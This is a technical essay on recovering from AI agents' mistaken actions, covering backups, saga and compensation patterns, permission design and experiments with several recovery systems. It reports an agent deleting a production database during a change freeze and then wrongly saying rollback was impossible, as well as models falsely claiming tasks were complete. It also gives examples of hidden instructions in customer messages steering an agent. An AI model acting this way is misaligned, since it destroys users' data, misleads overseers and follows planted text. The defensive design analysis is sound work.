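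The major cloud providers sell backups that meet more of these conditions. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes copies of storage volumes kept in separate vaults. If a customer deletes the volume, the copies survive and can be restored to a new one, so a PocketOS-style request would not remove them. Google also lets customers block deletion of the backups themselves. As with the first test of independence, this setting stops an agent only if none of the agent's credentials can turn it off.

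Microsoft has offered immutable storage for its Azure backup vaults since November 2024. This "write once, read many" storage accepts new data but won't change or delete it before a set date. Because the storage itself enforces the rule, it blocks early deletion requests from both dashboards and APIs. But the shop can't remove anything early either, including customer data that an agent copied there by mistake. A locked backup can also be incomplete or too old. Railway's guide recommends regular practice restores to measure how long recovery takes and how much recent data it loses.

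### Two other reported losses

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a platform for building applications, when it deleted a production database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried it anyway and wrote that "the rollback did work" (quoted in LatestLY, 2025).

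That operation returned the whole Replit project to an earlier point, which also discards later edits and database changes, as The Stack (2025) notes. It was not a rollback in the database sense, because the deletion had already taken effect. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and said the company had started separating development databases from production ones. According to Replit's *September 4, 2026* (2026), the company added daily backups of production databases, but customers have to turn them on.

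Lemkin and Crane both believed at first that they had lost data that still existed. Lemkin relied on the agent's answer and Crane on the warning in Railway's manual. Someone who makes this mistake may overwrite the data, so users should ask the provider what survives before rebuilding.

The cause of a third loss is disputed. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent with access to a production company's server had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeats the claim, which comes from anonymous sources. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that the edit was gone and the backup had failed. The raw footage survived, but editors have to start again, and the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027.

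TV4's explanation changed during the day. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, it first said it knew nothing about an AI agent, then that no AI agent had acted independently, and finally that its investigation had found human error at the production company, Mastiff, "and not AI". Mastiff declined to comment. The second statement left open the possibility that a person had directed an agent, which the third ruled out. Neither side has published evidence, so this is not a confirmed agent incident. The failed backup matters just as much whether an agent or a person deleted the season.

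### Deletions that nobody reports

News reports can't show how often agents delete the wrong data or how often safeguards save it. Suppose customers of a hosting company make 1,000 mistaken deletions in a year and restore 990 of the volumes within the waiting period. The public might hear about the other ten, just as it might hear about ten if the company had no waiting period and its customers had made only ten mistakes.

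The cases also do not show that agents are worse than people. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April described it as a personal mistake, and Railway designed its 48-hour delay with human mistakes in mind. Comparing agents with people would require the number of deletions each group requests and the share later cancelled. Railway records who schedules each deletion and whether anyone cancels it, so it could publish at least the cancellations. Separating agents from people would be harder, because an agent that uses a developer's token is recorded as the developer.

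## Sagas and compensating transactions

Restoring a deleted volume repairs one system, but the refund agent's tasks often change several systems. Suppose Asha orders a £40 kettle and changes her mind before the parcel leaves. The agent has to cancel the order in the shop's database, return the kettle to stock at an outside warehouse, refund her card through a payment provider and send a confirmation through an email service. If the provider rejects the refund after the first two changes, Asha has lost the kettle without getting her money back.

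### Why one transaction rarely covers all four systems

If all the data were in one database, the agent could use an atomic transaction, which makes either all of its changes or none. But the shop's database can't roll back a change in the warehouse's database.

Two-phase commit extends atomic transactions to several systems. A coordinator first asks each system to prepare its change. A system that can do so saves the change, locks the affected records and replies that it is ready to commit. If every system is ready, the coordinator tells them all to commit; otherwise, it tells them all to abort. A system that has replied that it is ready can't back out alone, because another may already have committed, so it has to wait for the coordinator. The classic protocol therefore blocks if the coordinator fails, as Gray and Lamport explain in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*. Their alternative uses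 2F + 1 coordinators and keeps working as long as at least F + 1 of them do, so three coordinators can tolerate the loss of one.

Extra coordinators don't help if the companies won't take part. A payment provider has little reason to let a customer's program lock its records, and the email service would have to hold a message until every other system was ready. Agents also make the locks more disruptive. If the agent waits an hour for Dana to answer a question, the warehouse's stock record could stay locked for that hour.

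### Splitting a long transaction into steps

In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) addressed a similar problem inside a single database system, where long transactions held resources and delayed shorter ones. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a saga, a sequence of smaller transactions that each take effect separately. Other users' transactions can run between these steps. The database system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions run to amend the partial result.

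Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, define this formally. A saga has steps T₁ to Tₙ and compensations C₁ to Cₙ₋₁. If it completes, its history is

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ.

If it aborts after step k, where k is less than n, its history is

T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁.

The compensations run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. The last step needs no compensation, since the saga is complete once that step commits. A step that fails partway doesn't need one either, because each step is an atomic transaction and its own system rolls it back.

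A compensation reverses the practical effect of its step but doesn't necessarily restore the earlier data. For example, it is enough for the warehouse to reserve a different kettle of the same model for Asha.

The guarantee also depends on every compensation eventually succeeding. Garcia-Molina and Salem relied on one database system to ensure this, but no single system can do so when four companies are involved.

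### Failure at each step

The table applies the original model to Asha's order.

| Step | Compensation | If this step fails, the saga runs |
|---|---|---|
| T₁: cancel the order | C₁: reinstate the order | Nothing |
| T₂: restock the kettle | C₂: reserve a kettle for Asha | C₁ |
| T₃: refund £40 | C₃: charge Asha £40 | C₂, then C₁ |
| T₄: send the email | None | C₃, then C₂, then C₁ |

The first three rows leave Asha with a paid order, as before. The last row follows the model but makes no business sense. Because the email service was down, the shop would charge Asha again for a kettle she doesn't want. Her bank might also decline the charge, which would leave the compensation unfinished.

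Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* avoids this by giving the saga a pivot, or point of no return. Steps before the pivot need compensations, and steps after it must be safe to repeat because the saga retries them until they succeed. The shop should make the refund the pivot. If the refund fails, the saga still runs C₂ and C₁. Once the refund succeeds, the saga retries the email until it is sent.

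Chrysanthis and Ramamritham describe another option, in which a saga can complete even if a "non-vital" step fails. A courtesy email could be non-vital, but the shop should treat a notice it is legally required to send as vital.

The agent should send the email last because nobody can unsend it. If it sent the email first and the warehouse then reported that the parcel had already left, Asha would have a written promise of a refund for a kettle that was still on its way. The shop could send a correction, but she might already have bought another kettle. The website Enterprise Integration Patterns gives a similar example, in which a company follows a mistaken letter with a phone call.

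An ordinary transaction can delay its messages until it commits. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham point out that sagas can't directly use this approach, because their steps commit one by one. Sending the message after the pivot has much the same effect.

The table also relies on the saga detecting whether a step failed. Suppose the refund request times out, the saga runs C₂ and C₁, and the provider then completes the refund. Asha now has both her £40 back and a kettle on order. arc42's *Saga Pattern*, part of a guide to software quality, lists the reverse race, in which a charge arrives after its refund.

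Temporal, which makes software for running workflows, recommends in *Saga Pattern* that each compensation be recorded before its step starts. A provider might charge a card and then fail before reporting success, in which case a compensation recorded only after success would never run. Because the compensation is recorded early, it must do no harm if the step never happened. For Asha's refund, the saga should find out the result first, as with any payment that times out.

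### When another customer buys the kettle

Each step of a saga takes effect immediately, so other people can act on a result that the saga later reverses. Suppose Asha's kettle was the last of its model:

1. The agent cancels her order, and the warehouse returns the kettle to stock.
2. Ben sees "1 in stock" and buys it.
3. The provider rejects Asha's refund because her card account has closed.
4. The saga tries to reserve a kettle for Asha, but there are none left.

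A single transaction would have hidden the kettle from Ben until the refund succeeded. Here the saga's second compensation fails, although every system followed its rules. Temporal advises logging a failed compensation and continuing with the others. In this case, continuing would reinstate an order the shop can't fill, so C₁ should wait until somebody finds a kettle. The shop could cancel Ben's order instead, but then Ben, who did nothing wrong, would lose his kettle.

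Database engineers call Ben's view of the stock a dirty read, because he read a change that was not yet final. A compensation can also cause a lost update. Suppose the warehouse has five kettles, the saga adds Asha's to make six, and customers buy three. If the compensation restores the old count of five, it erases three sales. It should instead subtract one from the current count of three, leaving two. A third problem is the fuzzy read, in which two steps of the same saga read different values because someone changed the record in between.

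Microsoft lists six standard countermeasures. The table applies them to the shop.

| Countermeasure | Example | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic lock | Mark the kettle "return pending" so that nobody can buy it | The shop can't sell it in the meantime |
| Commutative updates | Add or subtract one instead of writing a new total | Ben can still buy the last kettle |
| Pessimistic view | Restock only after the refund | Restocking must then succeed eventually |
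| Reread values | Check the order again just before refunding it | It can change after the check, unless the check and the refund are one operation |
| Version file | Log changes to the order and apply them in the right sequence | Every system that changes the order has to use the log |
| Choice by risk | Use a saga for a £40 order and a stricter method for £4,000 | The systems involved must support the stricter method |

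For Asha's order, moving the restocking after the refund is probably best. Ben can't buy the kettle until the refund has gone through, and the saga never needs C₂. If the warehouse's system is down, the saga can retry later. But the first step has to confirm that the parcel hasn't left, or the shop may refund a kettle it can't put back in stock.

*Managing data consistency in a microservice architecture using Sagas* (Richardson, 2019) gives an example of a semantic lock. While a saga is creating an order, the order's status is "pending", and a request to cancel it returns an error with an instruction to try again later. Without this rule, a customer could cancel an order and be surprised when it arrived.

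An order system that enforces the lock itself will refuse the agent's request too. If "pending" is only a label that programs are supposed to respect, an agent with general write access can change it, perhaps because it mistakes the error for a fault it should fix. Locks also need a time limit, since an agent might crash while holding one. But if the limit is shorter than Dana's lunch break, the lock on the kettle could expire while she is still deciding.

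Compensation is harder when several agents run at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) notes that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with others that have since changed the same data. Tallam adopts a method that detects such conflicts but doesn't specify how it would work for agents.

### Compensations that fail or come too late

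A compensation is an ordinary request to an outside system, so it can fail like any other. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* recommends saving the compensation's progress and making each step safe to repeat, so that it can resume after a crash. Temporal suggests not setting an overall deadline, so that compensations can retry until they succeed. Retrying works when the warehouse's system is down for an hour. If a request can never succeed, as when no kettle is left, the program should alert a person and list what it has and hasn't undone.

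Undoing everything may also be the wrong response. Microsoft gives the example of a traveller who has booked three flights but can't get a room at the chosen hotel. Offering another hotel is better than cancelling the flights, and the traveller should make the choice. Similarly, Asha wanted to cancel, so reinstating her order because her card account has closed would go against her wishes. Dana could offer a bank transfer or store credit instead.

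Some losses can't be reversed by a compensating transaction. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an agent that pays a holding deposit on a rented flat. The letting agency's own agent then demands the tenant's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the process, but the tenant forfeits the deposit. Putting the irreversible step last wouldn't help, because the flat stays on the market until the deposit is paid.

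Bhatia and Neuman argue that the system should show the tenant what has finished, what it has undone and what it can't undo, and let the tenant decide which loss to accept. A person could also negotiate with the agency, which the monitor can't do. The scenario is hypothetical, but the conflict between stopping an agent and completing its task is real. Asking the tenant is also risky, because a dishonest agency could take the deposit first, knowing that a tenant with money at stake is more likely to hand over the documents.

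Even a successful compensation adds to the history instead of erasing it, like a reversing entry in a ledger. If the saga cancels and reinstates Asha's order, she still has a paid order for the same kettle, but it may have a new number and a later delivery date. The shop may consider the two orders equivalent, though Asha may disagree if she needed the kettle by Friday. Some business rules prevent full recovery from the start, as when an airline keeps part of the fare for a cancelled flight.

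### A saga is not an authorisation control

A saga compensates when a step fails, but it doesn't check whether anyone wanted the steps. Suppose a hidden instruction in a customer's message leads the agent to cancel Ben's order instead of Asha's. The database cancels the order, the warehouse restocks the kettle, the provider refunds £40 and Ben gets an email. All four steps succeed, so the history is T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄, which satisfies the guarantee, and no compensation runs.

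Someone has to notice the mistake from outside the saga, and by then it may be hard to reverse. In the original model, a completed saga can no longer abort, and Chrysanthis and Ramamritham explain that the system then removes the information that the compensations need. They also define a version in which the last step has a compensation and the saga can abort later. Microsoft describes a workflow that stores instructions for undoing each step, so that a client can ask to cancel a completed operation. This would help Ben if he read the email and complained, although another customer might have bought the kettle by then.

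A saga works well alongside an authorisation control. Suppose Asha's order cost £70 and the provider lets the agent refund at most £50. The provider refuses the refund after the agent has cancelled the order and restocked the goods. The saga handles this refusal like any other failure and reverses the earlier steps. Without a saga, a correct refusal would leave the order cancelled but not refunded. The shop can avoid much of this work by also checking the amount before the first step.

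Reliable compensation could weaken authorisation. Bhatia and Neuman suggest that if mistakes become easy to undo, developers may let agents act on weaker evidence of what the user wants, to avoid annoying people with confirmation requests. They call this a moral hazard and acknowledge that nobody has measured it in working systems. As a remedy, they propose that every compensation permanently lower the responsible agent's reputation score. The shop would first need to establish what caused each compensation, because a warehouse outage can trigger the same one as an agent's mistake.

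### Permission to compensate

Compensations often need different permissions from the steps they undo. T₃ requires permission to refund cards, but C₃ requires permission to charge them. Giving the agent both would expand its effective authority considerably. If it then read a message falsely claiming that last week's 400 kettle refunds were mistakes, it could "compensate" for them by charging 400 customers £40 each, or £16,000 in total.

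Withholding the permission causes the opposite problem, because the agent can't repair what it has already done. Suppose the agent's token expires after ten minutes and the refund fails in the eleventh. The database then rejects the agent's attempt to reinstate the order. Similarly, if Dana notices strange behaviour and revokes the agent's credential halfway through, she stops further harm but also blocks the repair.

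Researchers have paid little attention to this case. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. None of the works it classified measured how well a system undoes a tool's effects after the agent's authority has lapsed.

Three recent designs handle the permission differently. Tallam treats compensation as part of the original policy, so a rule that allows an action under some condition also allows its reversal if the condition stops being true. Irreversible actions need explicit permission. This design avoids the expired-token problem, provided the systems that enforce the policy keep applying it. But it seems too permissive for C₃, because a customer who accepts a refund hasn't agreed to a later charge.

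*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) requires every request to an outside provider to pass the full set of checks, including the agent's permissions, the limits of the task and the budget. A compensation is another request, so it has to pass them too. These checks would stop the 400 charges if the task allowed only refunds. They could also block a legitimate repair, so someone has to plan for the compensation's permission before the task starts.

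Bhatia and Neuman propose putting the compensation inside the token that authorises the action, because an agent at another company receives only the token and never sees the original plan. Without the remedy in the token, that agent has no instructions for undoing its work. They concede that common token formats have no place for a remedy. A token that a service can verify offline also can't easily signal that the saga has aborted. If two companies are involved, it isn't settled which is legally responsible for carrying out the remedy.

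The shop could issue a separate permission for each compensation. For T₁, it might allow one reinstatement of Asha's order within 24 hours, and only after the saga has recorded a failure. A program outside the agent should hold the permission, so that revoking the agent's credential doesn't block the compensation. C₃ needs no permission if the refund is the pivot, because the saga then never runs C₃. The order of the steps therefore affects how much authority the shop has to grant.

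### Who runs the saga

In the simplest arrangement, the agent runs the saga itself. The model tracks which steps have succeeded and chooses the compensations when a step fails. If the agent's process crashes after restocking the kettle, the saga may be left unfinished. If the model gets the order number wrong, it may reinstate the wrong order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) makes a similar objection to SagaLLM, an earlier system that relies on a model to find the compensations and their inputs.

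A workflow engine is a separate program that runs the steps and saves its progress. Temporal's engine can continue a saga's compensations after the computer running it fails. *Janus* (2026) describes a coordinator that writes each record to a log before acting on it. If someone kills the coordinator at any point, it recovers the same state from the log and continues. The coordinator also saves the version of the rules under which a saga started, so a later software update doesn't change the meaning of a half-finished saga.

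The engine can itself fail, and every saga it runs depends on it. AWS's *Saga orchestration pattern* recommends running the saga on the company's Step Functions service, which spreads its capacity over several groups of data centres. Engineers can also do without a central engine by using choreography, in which each system reacts to events from the others. For example, the warehouse restocks the kettle when it receives the cancellation event. Microsoft warns that such sagas become hard to follow and test as they grow.

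An engine protects against an agent that crashes or forgets a compensation, but it doesn't check whether the saga is the right one to run. If the agent supplies Ben's order number, the engine cancels Ben's order. If the agent can also write the steps, it can use every permission the engine holds, much like the user of Tymshare's compiler. The shop should therefore define the four steps and their compensations in reviewed code and let the agent supply only the order number. The order system should check that the order belongs to the customer who made the complaint.

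A resource can also offer its own cancel operation, such as TigerBeetle's command to void a hold or Railway's option to restore a deleted volume. The agent then doesn't have to work out which request would undo the original action. Because the resource has a record of that action, it can reject a reversal that is repeated, for the wrong amount or past a deadline.

| Fault | Agent runs the saga | Engine runs fixed steps | Resource has a cancel operation |
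|---|---|---|---|
| The agent crashes halfway | The saga may stop there | The engine finishes or compensates | Someone else can cancel |
| The agent chooses a wrong compensation | It runs if the credential allows it | The agent has no such choice | The resource refuses a request that breaks its rules |
| The agent cancels Ben's order and all steps succeed | Nothing happens | Nothing happens | Dana can reverse it, if she notices in time |
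| The agent uses a credential to bypass the saga | No compensation is recorded | No compensation is recorded | The resource's rules still apply |

The cancel operation is the only one of the three that still works when the agent has bypassed the saga, because it doesn't depend on a record kept elsewhere. Dana can use it from her own account after suspending the agent. But permission to cancel has to be separate from the agent's permissions, because an agent that can cancel any refund before the provider sends the money can also cancel correct ones.

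Each cancel operation also covers only one resource. The payment provider may be able to stop Ben's refund, but it can't take his kettle out of stock again. Dana or an engine still has to call the other systems in a sensible order. She should reserve a kettle before she stops the refund, so that Ben doesn't lose both his money and the kettle if someone else has bought it.

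## Experiments on undoing agents' actions

Few researchers have tested whether software can undo what an agent has done. Only about 6% of the works covered by the survey *Always-On Agents* had a rollback mechanism, and having one doesn't mean it works.

Four systems from 2025 and 2026 provide some of that evidence. Their success rates matter less to the shop than where each system runs and what happens to a call that bypasses it.

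### SagaLLM: a model plans the recovery

In an ordinary saga, programmers write the compensation for each step in advance. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses language models for most of this work. The models select which data to record, identify how the steps depend on each other, and write both the compensations and the code that coordinates the agents, so developers don't have to write recovery code for every new task.

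SagaLLM's main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne for at most $5,000. A model drafts itineraries and revises them until the user approves one. SagaLLM then turns the plan into five bookings, each paired with a cancellation. If the Cologne hotel is full, a plain saga would cancel the train, the Berlin hotel and the outward flight, in that order. SagaLLM also records which bookings depend on which, so it can cancel only the bookings that the failure affects. Separate validation agents check each result before the saga continues.

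A preprint of the SagaLLM paper reports tests from March 2025 on four problems from REALM-Bench, a collection of planning tasks for agents. In one, a family has to cook a turkey and collect relatives in time for dinner at 6 p.m., but the father's flight lands three hours late. Claude 3.7, working alone, revised the schedule but left the oven unattended, allowed half an hour for an hour's drive and moved dinner to 6:30. In another, an accident near an airport triples travel times at 1 p.m., and DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to the airport although he had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM is meant to prevent such errors by storing completed actions in a log that replanning can't change.

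These cases support keeping the log outside the model, but they are weak evidence about undoing actions. "Compensation" here means revising a schedule, and REALM-Bench has no tools for booking or cancelling anything. Chang and Geng's preprint presents case studies without success rates. They also write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they print a schedule from OpenAI's o1 that gets everyone to the wedding 20 minutes before the photographs.

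*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, which presents a rival system, criticizes SagaLLM for relying on a model to choose compensations and for the amount of work it does when something unforeseen happens. SagaLLM then plans again, and each new plan can set off more compensations. In one task with a permanently broken machine and the usual limits removed, SagaLLM planned ten times and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. It used five million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

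The comparison may understate SagaLLM's performance. Its published code failed when RAC's developers ran it. They wrote to SagaLLM's developers, got no reply and repaired the code themselves, so some of SagaLLM's failures in the comparison may come from the repairs.

### RAC: a log and a fixed order of recovery

RAC moves part of the recovery from the model into ordinary code. Developers add it to an existing agent framework, and an interceptor then handles every tool call made through that framework. RAC works in five steps:

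1. The interceptor writes the call to a permanent log as "pending" and runs the tool. It then marks the call as completed or failed.
2. If a failure looks temporary, RAC waits and tries again. It uses error codes and a model to judge whether the failure is temporary.
3. If the retry fails, a model looks for another tool that could do the same job.
4. If that fails too, RAC reads the log and compensates for the earlier calls in reverse order. It takes the inputs from the log, such as the booking reference that a cancellation needs.
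5. RAC gives the agent a summary of what failed and what it undid, and the agent decides what to do next.

A developer can specify the compensation for each tool in the framework's settings, or the tool's supplier can name it in the tool's description. If neither does, a model chooses one. In most of the experiments, a model chose the compensations and only the order of the rollback was fixed, so RAC's results depended on the same kind of guess that its developers criticise in SagaLLM.

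The first set of tests ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. An agent without a recovery system succeeded in 82% of airline tasks, 90% of retail tasks and 45% of telecoms tasks. RAC reached 97%, 100% and 99%, and SagaLLM reached 97%, 98% and 100%.

However, an agent could also succeed by handing the customer over to a person and leaving everything unchanged. SagaLLM fully completed only 2% of the telecoms tasks, while RAC fully completed 99%. RAC also used 76% more text tokens on these tasks, probably in part because it did more of the work.

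On five REALM-Bench tasks, for which RAC's developers built the missing tools, the plain agent succeeded in all 15 runs, so these tasks hardly needed a recovery system. The main difference was in token use, with RAC using 9,000 to 33,000 text tokens per task and SagaLLM 52,000 to 250,000. For one of these tasks, the paper reports three RAC successes out of three in one table and one out of three in another.

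RAC's developers then added three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. The table shows successes out of three runs, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with the stronger GPT-5.4.

| Task | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine fails temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| A machine fails permanently | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
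| The last of three flight bookings fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

The flight task is closest to the shop's problem, because the agent has to cancel two bookings that succeeded. RAC did this in two of six runs, and each of the other systems did it in at most one. RAC also recorded 15 compensations with Gemini, although a run needs only two cancellations. Three runs per result are too few to establish how reliable any system is, but the table gives no reason to expect that a stronger model will solve the problem by itself.

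RAC's rollback also covers the agent's whole log. If the agent settles Ben's complaint about a late parcel and then fails to refund Asha, RAC may undo Ben's settlement too. The published algorithm stops the rollback at the first compensation that fails. That may be sensible for Asha's order, since reinstating it is pointless until the shop finds a kettle. It makes less sense for the three unrelated flights, where a failure to cancel the second would also leave the first passenger's flight booked.

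### A tool without a known compensation

If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is correct for a tool that looks up an order, but not for one that sends emails, which has no compensation because a sent email can't be undone.

Suppose the agent cancels Asha's order, emails her that £40 is on its way and then fails to refund her card. RAC finds a compensation for the cancellation but none for the email. It reinstates the order, but nothing prompts a correction to the email. The agent may then conclude from RAC's summary that everything is back to normal, while Asha is still expecting the £40.

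The developers considered raising an error whenever a compensation is missing. They decided against it because the error would also interrupt harmless calls, such as one that prints a line of text. They suggest letting users or a model decide which tools have side effects, but leave this for future work.

RAC could avoid the interruption by continuing with the rollback and listing every tool it could not classify as harmless. The shop would then have to mark its lookup tools as read-only, or Dana would receive long lists of harmless calls. But forgetting to mark a tool would result in an unnecessary entry in the list rather than an email being overlooked.

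### Atomix: irreversible actions wait

SagaLLM and RAC let each call take effect and handle the consequences afterward. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) separates running a tool from making its effect final. It connects each tool through an adapter, a short program that specifies what the tool affects and whether a later call can reverse it.

| Class of effect | Example | When the tool runs | If the agent's task fails |
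|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Reserve a hotel room | At once | Atomix runs the compensation |
| Bufferable | Write a temporary file | When the task commits | Atomix discards the request |
| Irreversible | Send an email or transfer money | When the task commits | Atomix discards the request |

Atomix lets a task commit after the program that coordinates the agents has declared that no more calls belong to it, and no earlier work on the same data can still arrive. It holds the email until then, even if the model calls the email tool first. A careful programmer gets the same effect in a saga by putting the email last, but Atomix does this automatically.

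A drawback of the delay is that the agent receives only a message that its request is queued. Suppose the shop classifies card refunds as irreversible and Asha's card account has closed. The agent finds out about the closed account only when the task commits, and by then Atomix may already have accepted the cancelled order as final. If a task ends with both a refund and an email, Atomix releases them one after the other, so the email may fail after the refund has gone through. Atomix records which of them took effect, but Mohammadi and colleagues explain that it can't do more unless the outside services support a joint commit.

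### Atomix under injected faults

To test recovery, Mohammadi and colleagues made tool calls fail at random while GPT-4.1 worked on retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent finished it and left no duplicate effects or failed compensations. They tested each method on 30 tasks.

At a fault rate of 30% per call, Atomix had a clean success rate of 57%, while six of the seven alternatives had rates between 0% and 7%. The alternatives included an ordinary saga and an agent with no protection. The test is harsh, because a task with ten calls has about a 3% chance of avoiding every fault (0.7¹⁰). Mohammadi and colleagues don't present the 30% fault rate as typical of real services.

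The seventh alternative was checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved state and repeats the work. It reached 53%, or 16 tasks compared with 17 for Atomix, a statistical tie. The two were also statistically tied in a larger test of 114 runs at a 10% fault rate, where Atomix reached 59% and checkpoint replay reached 54%.

A method that combines locks, a log and rollback had only 3% clean successes on τ-bench at the 30% fault rate. It came closer to Atomix on WebArena, where agents operate websites (48% compared with 57%), and on OSWorld, where they operate a desktop computer (32% compared with 37%). When faults came in bursts at a lower overall rate, an agent without protection completed 60% of its τ-bench tasks cleanly, compared with 67% for Atomix. The size of Atomix's advantage therefore depends on the benchmark and on how the faults are spread. Mohammadi and colleagues also built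 simplified versions of the alternatives for the comparison instead of testing finished products.

The benefit of waiting is clearer in the email test. Each method was tested on 500 cases in which a task failed for one of five reasons, such as a timeout or outdated data, and its email should not have been sent.

| Method | Invalid emails sent |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Reserve first, then confirm or cancel | 0 of 500 |
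| Locks, log and rollback | 0 of 500 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 of 500 |
| Saga | 400 of 500 |
| No protection | 500 of 500 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly classified | 300 of 500 |

Every method sent all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't avoid sending invalid emails by blocking everything. Checkpoint replay did almost as well as Atomix at completing tasks, but it repeated calls that had already sent an email. Two other methods also sent no invalid emails once developers had set them up for the email tool. Atomix's advantage over them is that it needs less code for each tool, about 17 lines compared with 30 to 50.

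The last row of the table shows how much depends on the classification. In a separate test of 200 trials for each kind of error, misclassifying tools let 17 irreversible effects through. An adapter that listed too little of the data its tool affects led to 66 conflicting results. Listing too much caused no errors, though it can make agents wait for each other unnecessarily. The shop should therefore classify a new tool as irreversible until someone has shown that its effects can be undone.

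Atomix also handles failed compensations more transparently than RAC handles missing ones. Mohammadi and colleagues made compensations fail at a rate of 30% in 600 transactions, and Atomix correctly reported all 43 transactions that had left some effects in place. When they turned this reporting off for another 600 transactions, Atomix labeled 36 incomplete recoveries as clean.

### Several agents and one order

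Compensation is riskier when another agent has since changed the same data. Mohammadi and colleagues tested a related problem with four agents, some trying to cancel an order and others trying to change its delivery address. When each call was locked but the whole task was not, the agents produced about five conflicting results per run, because an agent could read the order, pause to plan and then overwrite another agent's change.

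Atomix had no conflicting results in 100 runs. It records which version of the data an agent read. If another task changes the data before the commit, Atomix abandons the agent's task and retries it with the new version. A lock on the whole task was just as safe but made agents wait, even when they worked on different orders.

This protects only against agents that also use Atomix. If the shop classifies restocking Asha's kettle as reversible, Atomix restocks it immediately. Ben can then still buy the kettle before her refund fails, as in an ordinary saga. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can see reversible effects before the commit.

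### When nobody knows whether a request worked

A recovery system has to find out what a request did before it can undo the effects. The outcome is ambiguous when the request may have failed, may have taken effect or may still be on its way, usually because the reply was lost.

RAC's published algorithm doesn't treat this case separately. If the ledger posts Asha's refund but the reply is lost, RAC may classify the failure as temporary and send the refund again. Unless the tool adds an idempotency key, Asha could receive £80. Compensating is also difficult, because the refund's reference number was in the lost reply.

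Lost replies also explain much of Atomix's advantage. When lost replies were the only fault, at a rate of 10%, Atomix had 63% clean successes, the saga 43% and the unprotected agent 30%. When duplicate requests were the only fault, the unprotected agent had 73% and Atomix 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 30 tasks.

Asking the provider what happened doesn't always establish whether a retry is safe. The ledger may correctly show no refund for Asha while the request is still waiting in a queue. If the agent retries on that basis, both refunds may go through.

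*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a controller that keeps a list of everything that could have happened. For Asha's refund, the list might include "never arrived", "posted" and "still in the queue". The controller rejects any action that would cause harm in any listed case, however unlikely. It then chooses from the rest, which may include asking the provider, waiting, retrying, compensating or handing the task to a person. It reports the task as complete only if that is true in every case still on the list and no request still on its way could change the result.

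The researchers tested this on 37 cases they wrote themselves, such as an expired key or a partly finished batch. All the active methods used the same safety check but chose their next action differently. A planner that looked several steps ahead safely completed 28 cases, as did each of three simpler methods. The planner spent slightly less on simulated fees than one set of fixed rules (188 units compared with 192), but needed about 9.5 seconds of computing instead of 0.14. None of the methods caused a new violation. In this test, the safety check therefore mattered more than the choice of planner.

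In a second experiment, two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, proposed the actions. Each model worked through 29 of the same 37 cases twice, once with only the evidence and once with the planner's advice.

| | Evidence only | With the planner's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks safely completed | 9 of 58 | 30 of 58 |
| Actions proposed | 399 | 272 |
| Unsafe proposals | 317 | 123 |
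| False claims that the task was complete | 218 | 76 |

The advice clearly helped, though 11 of the 19 kinds of task showed no net difference. Zhu and colleagues didn't test advice from the simpler rules, which might have helped as much. The rules also did well without a language model, completing 28 of 37 cases. This experiment left out eight of those cases. Even if the rules completed all eight, they completed at least 20 of the other 29, or 69%, compared with 52% for the advised models. The comparison isn't exact, because each model could make only eight proposals per case, but it suggests that a shop with a short list of known failures should let fixed rules handle them.

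The larger limitation is that the provider was simulated, and the controller had a complete list of its possible delays and failures. A real payment provider is unlikely to publish such a list. If the list omits what happened, the controller may mark a task as complete when it isn't. A provider can prevent this error by recognising repeated requests and reporting their final result, but better reasoning by the agent can't.

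### Wrong calls that succeed

Nearly all these experiments begin with a fault, such as a broken machine or a lost reply. Recovery starts when the recovery system receives an error or detects that the data has changed. An agent that misunderstands its task may produce no such signal.

If the agent cancels Ben's order instead of Asha's and every step succeeds, RAC's log contains only completed calls, so RAC has nothing to retry or roll back. Atomix commits the task and releases the email to Ben. The same would happen with PocketOS's database, because the hosting company's API carried out the deletion as the agent requested.

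Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 22 actions that were technically valid but wrong for the task. Atomix by itself committed all 22, but it committed none when they added a validation rule that ran before each commit. Someone has to write such a rule, and it can catch only the mistakes it describes. In Ben's case, a rule could compare the customer on the order with the customer who complained.

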